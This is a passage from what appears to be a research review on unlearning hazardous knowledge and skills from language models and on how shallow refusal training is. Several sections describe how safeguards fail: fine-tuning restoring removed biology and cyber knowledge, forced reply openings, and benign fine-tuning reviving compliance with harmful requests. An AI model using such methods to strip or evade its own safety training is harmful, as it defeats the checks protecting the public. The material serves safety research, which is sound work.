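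Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and changed weights only in layers 5 to 7. The model's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on its cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25%. Its MMLU score fell by one point. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They concede that editing three layers may obscure the knowledge more than remove it.

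RMU needs tuning for each model. The best value of its coefficient c was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the larger Yi-34B. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) introduced a variant, Adaptive RMU, that sets c to a multiple of the original activation's length, so the developer no longer has to search for a new c at every layer.

### One RMU step on Perl and Python

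Suppose the forget set contains the Perl line `push @names, $n;` and the retain set contains the Python line `names.append(n)`. Both lines add an item to a list. The example uses one token from each line and activations with two entries instead of thousands. The activations and their changes are invented, but c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 are the settings used for Zephyr-7B. If u is (0.6, 0.8), the point c·u is (3.9, 5.2).

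| | Perl token | Python token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the step | (0.9, −0.8) | (1.0, 0.5) |
| Where the loss pulls it | (3.9, 5.2) | (1.0, 0.5) |
| Loss before the step | 45 | 0 |
| Activation after the step | (1.2, −0.2) | (1.1, 0.7) |
| Loss after the step | 36 | 1,200 × 0.05 = 60 |

The gradient at the Perl token is proportional to h(t) − c·u, a formula given in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). In this example, h(t) − c·u is (−3.0, −6.0), and training moves the activation a tenth of that distance in the opposite direction. The Python token contributes nothing to the first step because its activation hasn't yet moved. But training can only change weights, and the same weights process both lines, so the Python activation changes too.

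In the second step, the Python token's loss is larger than the Perl token's, and the pull on the Python activation back to (1.0, 0.5) is over 40 times as strong as the push on the Perl activation. Training therefore favors weight changes that enlarge the Perl activation and restore the Python one. This can succeed only if the edited layers can distinguish the two contexts, which is harder the more the languages have in common.

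In the WMDP experiments, Li and colleagues collected benign biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles because text too close to the target retaught the model what was being removed. With little in the retain set to mark where the target ended, RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing each activation as a whole, without regard to which parts encode the target.

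### ELM and representation rerouting

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, gave the model something definite to say instead. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), adapts the idea behind ESD to text. It runs the original model on a target document with an introduction that presents the writer as an expert, and again with one that presents a novice. The training target for each next token is proportional to

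p · (p with novice introduction / p with expert introduction)^η,

where p is the original probability and η sets the strength. If a Perl keyword has probability 0.2, but 0.4 for the expert and 0.1 for the novice, then at η = 1 its share falls to 0.05 before rescaling. ELM trains LoRA add-ons on early layers towards this target, with a retain term and, for smaller models, a further term for fluency. On Zephyr-7B it removed about as much as RMU, and a second language model found its text on the target much less garbled, with a perplexity (a measure of how unexpected text is) of 10.9 against 24.8. RMU had the lower perplexity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 3.0 against 7.4, but it had also removed less there, leaving 46.2% on WMDP's biology questions compared with ELM's 32.2%.

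Representation rerouting, often called circuit breakers, keeps RMU's approach but drops the random point. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, penalise any positive cosine similarity between the edited and original activations on harmful text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss reaches zero once the edited activation no longer points even partly in the original direction. A retain term holds other activations in place, and its weight rises during training while the weight on rerouting falls. The harmful text consists of harmful answers instead of documents about a subject, so the method aims to interrupt the model while it is producing such an answer, whatever the prompt. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it cut the average success rate of a set of attacks from 38.1% to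 3.8%, while a conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that the original paper may have overestimated this robustness.

### K-FADE: choosing the least disruptive change

All these methods take many small steps and rely on a retain term to correct the side effects. Second-order methods estimate the side effects before taking the step. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, start from KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities has moved from another and is zero if nothing has changed. For a small weight change δ, the divergence on retained text is approximately

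½ δᵀGδ.

The matrix G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, records the curvature: how sharply the model's predictions on retained text respond to a change in each weight or combination of weights. If g is the gradient that raises the error on the forget set, the best small step is proportional to

G⁻¹g.

Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the step in directions that strongly affect the model's predictions on retained text and enlarges it in the others. Suppose a model has two weights that affect the target equally, so g = (1, 1). Predictions on retained text are a hundred times more sensitive to the first weight, so G has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Plain gradient ascent changes both weights by 0.5, which produces a divergence of 0.126 on retained text. The Gauss-Newton step changes them by 0.01 and 0.99, which has the same effect on the target but produces a divergence of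 0.005.

For a real model, G would have billions of rows and columns. The method, K-FADE, therefore uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and builds its part of G from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing how the predictions respond to the layer's outputs. K-FAC accounts for how weights within a layer interact. An approximation that needed less computation but ignored those interactions did substantially worse on TOFU.

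McKinney and colleagues needed eight large steps, four for each subject, to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B. They compared the result with the published RMU and ELM versions of the same model. The last column gives 100 times the average KL divergence from the original model on answers to 30,000 everyday instructions.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Conversation (of 10) | Change in everyday answers |
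|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 6.7 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 5.3 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 2.9 |

The three methods removed the same amount, and their MMLU scores are within a point of each other, but K-FADE changed everyday answers little more than half as much as RMU did (last column). The methods also caused different kinds of damage that the averages don't show. RMU and K-FADE left most answers nearly unchanged but produced gibberish on a few, typically about viruses or hacking. K-FADE's worst cases were mostly in cell biology, virology and genetics, so its advantage is clearest on subjects far from the target. ELM caused fewer extreme failures, but it slightly altered nearly all answers and made the model noticeably worse at programming, with non-sequiturs in response to simple C programs.

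On TOFU, a single K-FADE step was enough to remove 10% of the authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model's answers about them from those of a model that had never learned them (p = 0.85, compared with 0.02 for a simplified form of NPO). The test compared only outputs, however, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the families of gradient-based methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the material.

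Fine-tuning reverses K-FADE's removal too. After 200 training steps on biology papers, nearly all of the lost WMDP performance was back, and for RMU and ELM even Wikipedia articles were enough. But the developer can store the difference that unlearning made to the weights and add it again:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

Adding the difference lowered the biology score again, even after fine-tuning on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's difference than with RMU's or ELM's. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could therefore repeat the removal with little compute after each fine-tuning run. This doesn't protect open-weight models, because their users can choose not to add the difference. Methods such as RepNoise and TAR instead try to make the weights resist retraining.

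*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* also protects retained text within the edit itself, by projecting the edit onto directions meant to leave that text unaffected. It reports lower WMDP scores and higher MMLU scores than both NPO and RMU.

### Finding the concept before editing it

K-FADE finds harmless directions without identifying what any of them represent. Localisation methods first look for the parts of the model that carry the target and then edit only those. Many concentrate on the MLP layers, which seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Such a layer produces its output by adding up vectors stored in its weights,

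output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …,

where the text determines the amounts aᵢ. Deleting the vectors that respond to golf would be simple if each served one concept, but a single vector often serves several, and one concept is often spread over many vectors.

A sparse autoencoder can help separate them. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large collection. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) apply such autoencoders to the stored vectors themselves. Their method, PISCES, has four steps.

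1. For each feature, the program calculates which words it makes more or less probable. It picks those whose words mostly concern the target, and a person checks the selection.
2. It breaks every stored vector down into features and selects the vectors in which a target feature is strong.
3. In those vectors it replaces the amount of the target feature with a negative number and leaves the other features as they were.
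4. It reassembles the vectors and puts them back into the model.

If a vector contains 3 units of a golf feature and 2 of a baseball feature, the edited vector might contain −4 of golf and still 2 of baseball. The program does not edit weakly related vectors because reassembling each one introduces a small error, and these errors would add up across thousands of vectors.

In Google's small Gemma 2 model, PISCES reduced accuracy on questions about the erased concepts to 14.3% of its original level and preserved 84.1% on similar subjects. RMU left 21.8% and preserved 77.2%. ELM removed about as much as PISCES, leaving 15.0%, but preserved only 53.9%. PISCES therefore improves mainly on selectivity. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which compared the methods on eight concepts with open-ended questions, also found that PISCES and RMU removed similar amounts. Accuracy on Gemma was 6.5% with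 PISCES and 8.2% with RMU, and on Llama 3.1 it was 5.3% and 4.8%. PISCES depends on the autoencoder having a coherent feature for the target. Such a feature is plausible for golf or uranium but less so for a skill such as debugging, which draws on many kinds of knowledge.

Other methods use the same features without changing the weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) holds selected features at fixed values while the model runs. This edit is easier to interpret than RMU's changes to the weights. But as with the prototype method for images, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit.

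Parameter decomposition, a more ambitious form of localisation, tries to split a model's weight matrices into sums of simpler components, so that the model needs only a few of them to process any one piece of text. A developer could then subtract the components that the model uses only for Perl, without training a separate autoencoder on the activations. Like PISCES, this method assumes that the target has its own separable parts. Shankar and colleagues judge that this assumption holds only approximately in large models. Other researchers have directly tested whether localising a target makes its removal more selective.

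## Does unlearning spare related knowledge and skills?

An average exam score is too coarse a measure of collateral damage to show whether locating a target makes its removal more selective. *RippleBench* sorts its questions by how far their subject is from the target. Its developers extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic. A language model then turned facts from those articles into 352,961 multiple-choice questions.

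For the topic "influenza B virus", the ten nearest articles include other influenza strains. Rhinovirus ranks between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. Articles beyond the 500th, which include lists of films, have almost nothing to do with the topic. The developers also asked crowd workers which of two ranked articles was closer to a topic. The workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one article was very close and the other distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. The distances can therefore reliably sort articles into broad bands, but not into an exact order.

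The result of the test is a ripple curve, which shows how much accuracy the edit cost at each distance x:

R(x) = average of [U(θ₀, c) − U(θ, c)] over all topics c at distance x from the target.

U is the share of questions about topic c that a model answers correctly, θ₀ is the original model, and θ is the edited one. The curve shows the drop in accuracy at each distance. If the original model answers 80% of the questions at some distance correctly and the edited model answers 65%, the curve's value there is 0.15. A perfectly selective edit would give a curve that is high across the target subject and zero beyond it.

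### How the damage fades with distance

The developers drew ripple curves for eight methods applied to Llama3-8B-Instruct, including RMU, ELM, representation rerouting, RepNoise and TAR. All eight did more damage near the target than further away. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance grew. But with TAR and GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, accuracy fell sharply at every distance, including on subjects unrelated to bioweapons.

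The curve's shape seems to depend much more on the method than on the model. In repeat tests, ELM's curve was nearly the same on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B as on Llama, and RMU's was nearly the same on Zephyr-7B as on Llama. A developer could learn a good deal about a method's side effects from tests on someone else's model, although this has been checked for only two methods.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found the same pattern with ordinary subjects. They made 100 forget sets from ten groups of Wikipedia passages and unlearned each from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods. In all six combinations of model and method, predictions worsened most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject, and least on other subjects. When they also tested gradient ascent on Llama with multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the target, 3.6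 on the same subject and 2.9 on unrelated ones, which is a lot of general damage for a modest removal.

Some of this damage is predictable. Su and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate, before any unlearning, how much of the damage to a forget set would spread to a given test set. The most useful inputs were comparisons between the two sets, such as their similarity in meaning. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best version explained 71% of the variation on a subject excluded from its training data. A developer could use such estimates to choose between forget sets or decide which neighbours to test.

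The ripple curves also show that the methods removed less than their WMDP scores suggest. Edited models scored much higher on the questions closest to a WMDP item than on the items themselves, a difference *RippleBench* calls the "bomb-next-door" gap. *RippleBench* suggests that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the concepts behind them. Ambiguous words may add to the gap, such as "mole", which is a unit in chemistry and an animal in zoology. Some of the gap is desirable, because a model should still know about rhinovirus. But the nearest article to "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization", which a developer would presumably want the edit to cover.

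The size of the gap is uncertain because RippleBench's questions are easier to guess than WMDP's. Option C is correct in 44% of RippleBench's questions, so a model that always chose C would score 44%, compared with about 25% for guessing on WMDP. The difference does not distort the ripple curves, because they compare two models on the same questions.

### Why a general exam misses the damage

Earlier work scored the same eight edited models on MMLU and reported little loss, but few MMLU questions test the knowledge that unlearning damages most. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested that knowledge directly. They took keywords from 200 of the biology documents used for unlearning and had a language model write harmless questions based on them. They then removed any question that the documents could answer, which left 105. A second language model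 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

The published RMU version of Zephyr-7B lost only about one point on MMLU. But on the harmless biology questions, its average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of its answers got the lowest grade, which usually meant they were incomplete or gibberish. None of the original model's answers got that grade. Part of the difference between the two results comes from the format, since a model can pick the right letter in a multiple-choice exam and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph on the subject.

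Ko and colleagues then trained another model to search for harmless questions that the edited model would answer badly. The edited model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of the questions the search found, including one about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Such questions are therefore easy to find, but 98.7% is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the search kept only questions that had already produced bad answers.

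An unlearned model may also answer a harmless question correctly but fail on the same question when other text in the prompt resembles the target. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. RMU's accuracy dropped from 56.4% to 29.4%, close to guessing. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but answered "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a preface about a biosecurity review. Biology teachers and safety officers would often write prompts like that.

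Adding the lost knowledge to the retain set worked badly as a repair for Ko and colleagues. They used LLMU, the gradient-ascent method that did poorly on WMDP, to unlearn 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. Fine-tuning the edited model on the harmless questions it now failed restored its answers to them, but also revived harmful content in 10% or 90% of responses, depending on the training objective. Restarting the unlearning with the lost questions in the retain set kept harmful content at zero, but the share of neighbouring questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6% over three rounds, and each round created new gaps elsewhere.

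### Deleting Perl while keeping Python and Bash

These tests all concern knowledge, but Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested a skill. In experiments published in November 2026, they tried to remove the open-weight model Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl without making it worse at Python or Bash. They ran the model's programs against test suites, giving it four attempts at each of 33 Perl problems. They used the same limits on collateral damage as in the worked example above.

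The first method tested was a version of RMU applied to all 36 layers. The model initially solved 0.939 of the Perl problems. This fell slowly to 0.455 after 367 training steps, then to 0.114 six steps later, so a developer would have had almost no time to stop between those last two values. The decline under RepNoise was even more abrupt. In each of eight runs, much of the remaining Perl ability disappeared in a single step, and later checkpoints had lost 0.20 to 0.25 on Bash.

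The usual training measurements did not reliably show how much programming skill a model had lost. The probability that a model assigns to correct Perl code takes little compute to track, so Proud and Fram checked how much working Perl models could still write when this probability had fallen to a set threshold. By then, RepNoise models had lost 76% to 93% of their original pass rate, while models edited with NPO had lost only 8% to 15%. Someone removing a programming skill therefore has to run the model's programs repeatedly during training.

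Editing fewer layers made the decline more gradual. Proud and Fram edited one, three, nine, 18 or all 36 layers, with five runs of each, and looked for a "clean stop", a checkpoint at which the model had lost enough of its Perl ability while every measured neighbour was still within its limit. All five single-layer runs had a clean stop, compared with zero to two of the five runs for each wider edit. Facts were easier to remove cleanly than Perl. When the target was a set of invented facts about film directors, at least two of the five runs had a clean stop for every choice of layers.

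The single-layer result is weaker than it sounds. A clean stop required the model to lose only a little over half of its Perl performance, so it could still solve about 41% of the problems. Proud and Fram also picked the stopping points afterwards from saved checkpoints, which is easier than stopping at the right moment. Training on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five models. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the choice of layers and the effective strength of the edit changed with it.

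In 3 of 5 runs that tried to stop the all-layer edit during training, Bash exceeded its damage limit before Perl reached its target. The retain set in those runs contained Python but no Bash. Five more runs used a retain set in which half of the programming examples were Bash, and Bash still exceeded its limit first in all five. The two sets of runs were done separately, so they don't show that adding Bash made the problem worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

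These experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, in public models of at most 8 billion parameters. Perl is a fair stand-in for a skill that is closely related to others, but attacking a computer network or producing a pathogen involves many steps that draw on different kinds of knowledge. Larger models might store such skills more separately or mix them more thoroughly with others, and these results don't show which.

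### Does finding the target first help?

There was already reason to doubt that localisation would solve this problem, although an edit confined to the weights that serve Perl should leave Bash alone. According to *LACUNA* (2026), earlier work by Hase and colleagues found that editing the weights a localisation method picks out has no causal effect on whether unlearning succeeds. Proud and Fram tried four localisation methods on facts, and none clearly outperformed untargeted edits.

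Two of the four were forms of parameter decomposition. In a model with 67 million parameters, Proud and Fram rewarded the decomposition for producing components that they could delete without side effects. None of six settings worked, even on the 34 facts used to fit the components. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged other facts or general text. In Qwen3-1.7B, deleting components linked to film directors was more specific than deleting random ones. But neighbouring film facts began to degrade when accuracy on the directors had fallen only from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but Proud and Fram didn't check its side effects after a drop that large, so the comparison is incomplete.

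PISCES is a method that edits sparse-autoencoder features. On Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland, models edited with PISCES resisted retraining better than comparable RMU models. However, several models also did so when Proud and Fram applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features. The resistance may therefore come from how PISCES changes weights and depend little on where it changes them. The question remains open because the random edits had removed less to begin with.

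The last method reset the embeddings of names, which cut recall of facts about 27 targets to 0.06 in the 67-million-parameter model. But it requires each name to have its own token, and in Qwen3 only 1 of 307 tokens checked met that condition. Most names there are made of pieces shared with other words.

A failed localisation experiment is hard to interpret because nobody knows where the model stored the fact. The method may have picked the wrong weights, or the fact may have no separate location. Comparing the chosen weights with those picked by a second localisation method only shows whether the two methods agree. LACUNA avoids this problem by setting which weights will store a fact before the model learns it, so localisation methods can be tested against a known location.

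### The entanglement argument

Barez and colleagues argue that even the best method would cause some collateral damage. Unlike a fact, which may be stored in one place, a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. Most of those pieces are harmless and useful. If an edit removes only the dangerous combination, the model may rebuild it from the pieces, as in their example of chemical synthesis routes. If the edit also removes the pieces, the model loses benign abilities that depend on them. For example, writing exploits requires ordinary programming skill and knowledge of how software fails, which a model also needs to write secure code. They add that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice them in its own work.

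Barez and colleagues base this argument on how capabilities are built, and they ran no experiments to measure how much related knowledge and skill a clean removal must sacrifice. The amount depends on why the target and its neighbours are connected. One fact may follow logically from others, a skill may consist of other skills, or two things may be connected only because they appeared together in the training data. *RippleBench* gives the example of two researchers whose names often occur in the same documents although their work is unrelated. An edit targeting one may suppress both, even though nothing about that researcher can be inferred from the other.

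Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested logical dependence by itself in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules that connect these relationships. Suppose the fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost this fact may still retain the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, from which anyone can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. A removal counts as deep only if the removed fact no longer follows from what is left.

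Some loss is then unavoidable, but it can be small. Breaking this deduction requires removing only one fact, either the husband or the father. Other chains of facts may lead to the same conclusion, and at least one fact in each must also be removed. Wu and colleagues call a set of removals minimal if restoring any part of it would make the target deducible again. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, so a developer would usually have a choice of what to remove.

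The methods they tested did far more damage than that. They tried gradient ascent, NPO and two others on four language models, with a single fact as the target. Either the target remained deducible, or the model lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. That count excludes the minimal set of facts closest to what the method had removed, so blocking the deduction did not require this loss. Results were better on the larger models. The researchers applied the rules themselves, so the test shows what someone could deduce from the model's remaining facts, not whether the model would deduce it unaided.

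### Which damage could a better method avoid?

No unlearning method can stop a model from inferring a fact while preserving both its ability to reason and all the premises that imply the fact. It can only remove the premises whose loss does the least damage. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) takes this approach, working backwards from a target fact to find which supporting facts to remove.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the target doesn't depend on, because the two appear together in text or are worded similarly. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier research in which unlearning most damaged answers to questions with the same sentence structure as the target. For example, unlearning when the historian Benedetto Varchi was born can affect the answer to when Donald Trump was born.

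One way to identify avoidable damage is to compare the edited model with one trained from the start without the target data. If the retrained model still handles related skills well, the edited model's losses on them were avoidable. Dolgova and Stich (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. After they removed the digit 9 from a model that reads handwriting, the digits most similar to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to the retrained model. They also proved that, for gradient ascent in a simple linear model, the extra error on a retained example grows with the square of its similarity to the deleted one. An example with a similarity of 0.8 therefore has 16 times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.2.

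Their analysis also suggests why larger retain sets help less than expected. In a simplified model of unlearning with random labels, further training on the retained examples made the edited model match the retrained one on those examples, but it could still be wrong on other examples close to the deleted data. Dolgova and Stich therefore replaced the random labels with the outputs of a small network trained only on similar retained pictures. On a dataset of everyday pictures in 100 categories, this brought the edited model much closer to the retrained one, especially near the deleted data.

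Ling and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. RMU moves activations on target text towards a random point, while RA² moves them towards the nearest activations that retained text produces, which the later layers can process. At matched levels of removal, the two methods had almost the same MMLU score. When a WMDP question came first, RA² scored 43.0% against RMU's 29.4%, and it still answered "chlorophyll" after the biosecurity preface. RA² avoided about half of RMU's drop, so at least half of the damage came from RMU's method. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) more simply gives retained examples close to the forget set more weight in training.

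It is harder to say how far such improvements can go for a skill. Perl shares loops, functions and text processing with Python, and a model that kept all of these could probably work out some Perl from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers can list every fact and rule about an invented family, and so calculate the smallest loss that would be enough for unlearning. Nobody has such a list for Perl or exploit writing, so researchers cannot yet say how much of the damage to Bash a better edit would have avoided.

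## Does safety fine-tuning remove a capability or only the willingness to use it?

Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse certain requests and doesn't try to remove what the model knows about them, so it doesn't have to separate knowledge of Perl from knowledge of Bash. Most of the evidence suggests that the knowledge stays. Users can easily disrupt the refusals, even without meaning to.

### What refusal training optimises

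In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, the developer pairs each harmful request x with a written refusal r and minimises

−Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁), over all tokens t of the refusal.

Safety fine-tuning on refusals uses ordinary next-token training. To teach a model to refuse Perl requests, for example, the training data might pair "Write a Perl script that sorts a list" with "I can't help with Perl". The loss falls as the model assigns that reply a higher probability. The loss doesn't measure whether the model could still write the script, so training doesn't target the skill itself.

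Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also uses an example h of the answer the model should avoid. For each request it minimises

−log σ(β · [log(p(r | x) / p₀(r | x)) − log(p(h | x) / p₀(h | x))]),

where p₀ is the probability before training, β sets the strength and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.01 once the refusal has become 100 times more probable relative to the script. DPO can therefore make the script less probable, which sounds closer to removal. But the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the script's first token becomes 100 times less probable, so does the whole script, even if the model would write every later line exactly as before.

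### Why the change concentrates on the first few words

Safety training seems to teach models a shortcut, which is to change mainly the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned how a refusal continues during pretraining, so safety training only needed to supply the first words. On harmful answers, the predictions of models with and without safety training also differed most over the first few tokens.

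They attribute this to the training examples. People who write refusals rarely begin to answer a harmful request and then stop. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, another common method, scores the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful text that training would penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why later tokens in a refusal change the model less during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If, before this training, the model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that point is at most C√(2ε), where C is a constant. At ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2C, so the token has little effect on the weights. In the two Llama models measured, however, these probabilities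 rose after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5, where the limit is C and rules nothing out. The argument therefore doesn't show how much less the later tokens change the model.

Newer training methods can extend the effect further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current alignment as shallow, has the model assess a request before answering and spreads the change across that assessment. Both papers measured the probability of certain texts, so neither shows that a model has lost the underlying knowledge.

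### Layered Unlearning: one inhibitor or several?

If training after pretraining only suppresses abilities, a single mechanism might suppress many facts at once. Lifting it for some facts should then bring back the others. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call this mechanism an inhibitor, and tested the idea with unlearning methods in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*.

Layered Unlearning splits the material to remove into sets A, B and C. Ordinary unlearning removes all three together, so a single shared inhibitor can suppress them all. Layered Unlearning first removes A while training the model to keep B and C, then removes A and B while keeping C, and finally removes all three. The first stage should create an inhibitor that affects only A, since a shared one would also suppress B and C. Later retraining on B or C should leave that inhibitor in place.

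The prediction held in only one direction. In a small classifier with two sets, retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Qian and colleagues then used RMU to remove WMDP knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Retraining on questions from C brought accuracy on A to 43% with ordinary RMU and to 26%, close to chance, with layered RMU. Retraining on A brought accuracy on C to 45% with ordinary RMU and 50% with layered RMU, so layering gave no protection in that direction. Layering also protected A less against retraining on documents than on questions, with accuracy reaching 36%, compared with 50% for ordinary RMU.

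The sets contain different questions, so practice on C teaches the model few of the answers in A. The recovery of A after ordinary RMU therefore suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. It is less certain whether refusal training creates the same kind of inhibitor. Qian and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to refusal training, but they tested only unlearning. They also inferred Zephyr's inhibitors from its scores without locating them.

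### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

By 2024, researchers had observed that benign fine-tuning could weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, each version trained on 1,600 examples from one of five ordinary datasets. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The table shows that share for some of the models, in percent. Training used LoRA except where stated.

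| Model | Before | Versions with a rise of 10 points or more | After, in those versions | After, in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6 | 1.7–15.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
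| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7 | 9 of 9 | 53.5–84.4 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1 | 9 of 9 | 40.6–70.8 | – |

How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, though the maths problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed the result by up to 26 points, so a user can't rely on the choice of dataset to keep refusals intact.

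A small amount of fine-tuning data can greatly weaken refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fully fine-tuned models on 100 Alpaca examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. This fine-tuning was harsh enough to lower Llama's MMLU score by 14 points as well. With LoRA, 100 examples did not weaken refusal in either model. After 5,000 examples, Llama gave harmful answers 44.8% of the time and Qwen 9.1%, while Llama's MMLU score fell by only three points.

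Extra refusal training gave little protection against later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 more refusals, which cut its rate of harmful answers to zero, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. With only 256 extra refusals, the rate after fine-tuning was 85.7%, higher than with no extra refusals.

General instructions of this kind don't teach a model how to carry out the harmful requests in the test, so any useful content in its answers must come mostly from knowledge it already had. However, these studies used other language models to judge whether an answer complied, and didn't test whether the instructions in the answer would work. A rise in compliance therefore shows that the model's willingness has returned, but is weaker evidence of how capable the model is.

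### Does the model still recognise a harmful request?

Cao and colleagues tested whether benign fine-tuning weakens refusals by removing a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version, including a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

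The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the start of the answer. In versions that had become less likely to refuse, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at that point fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other versions. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 in the original Llama. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52 and the model answered it, while after training on maths problems it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

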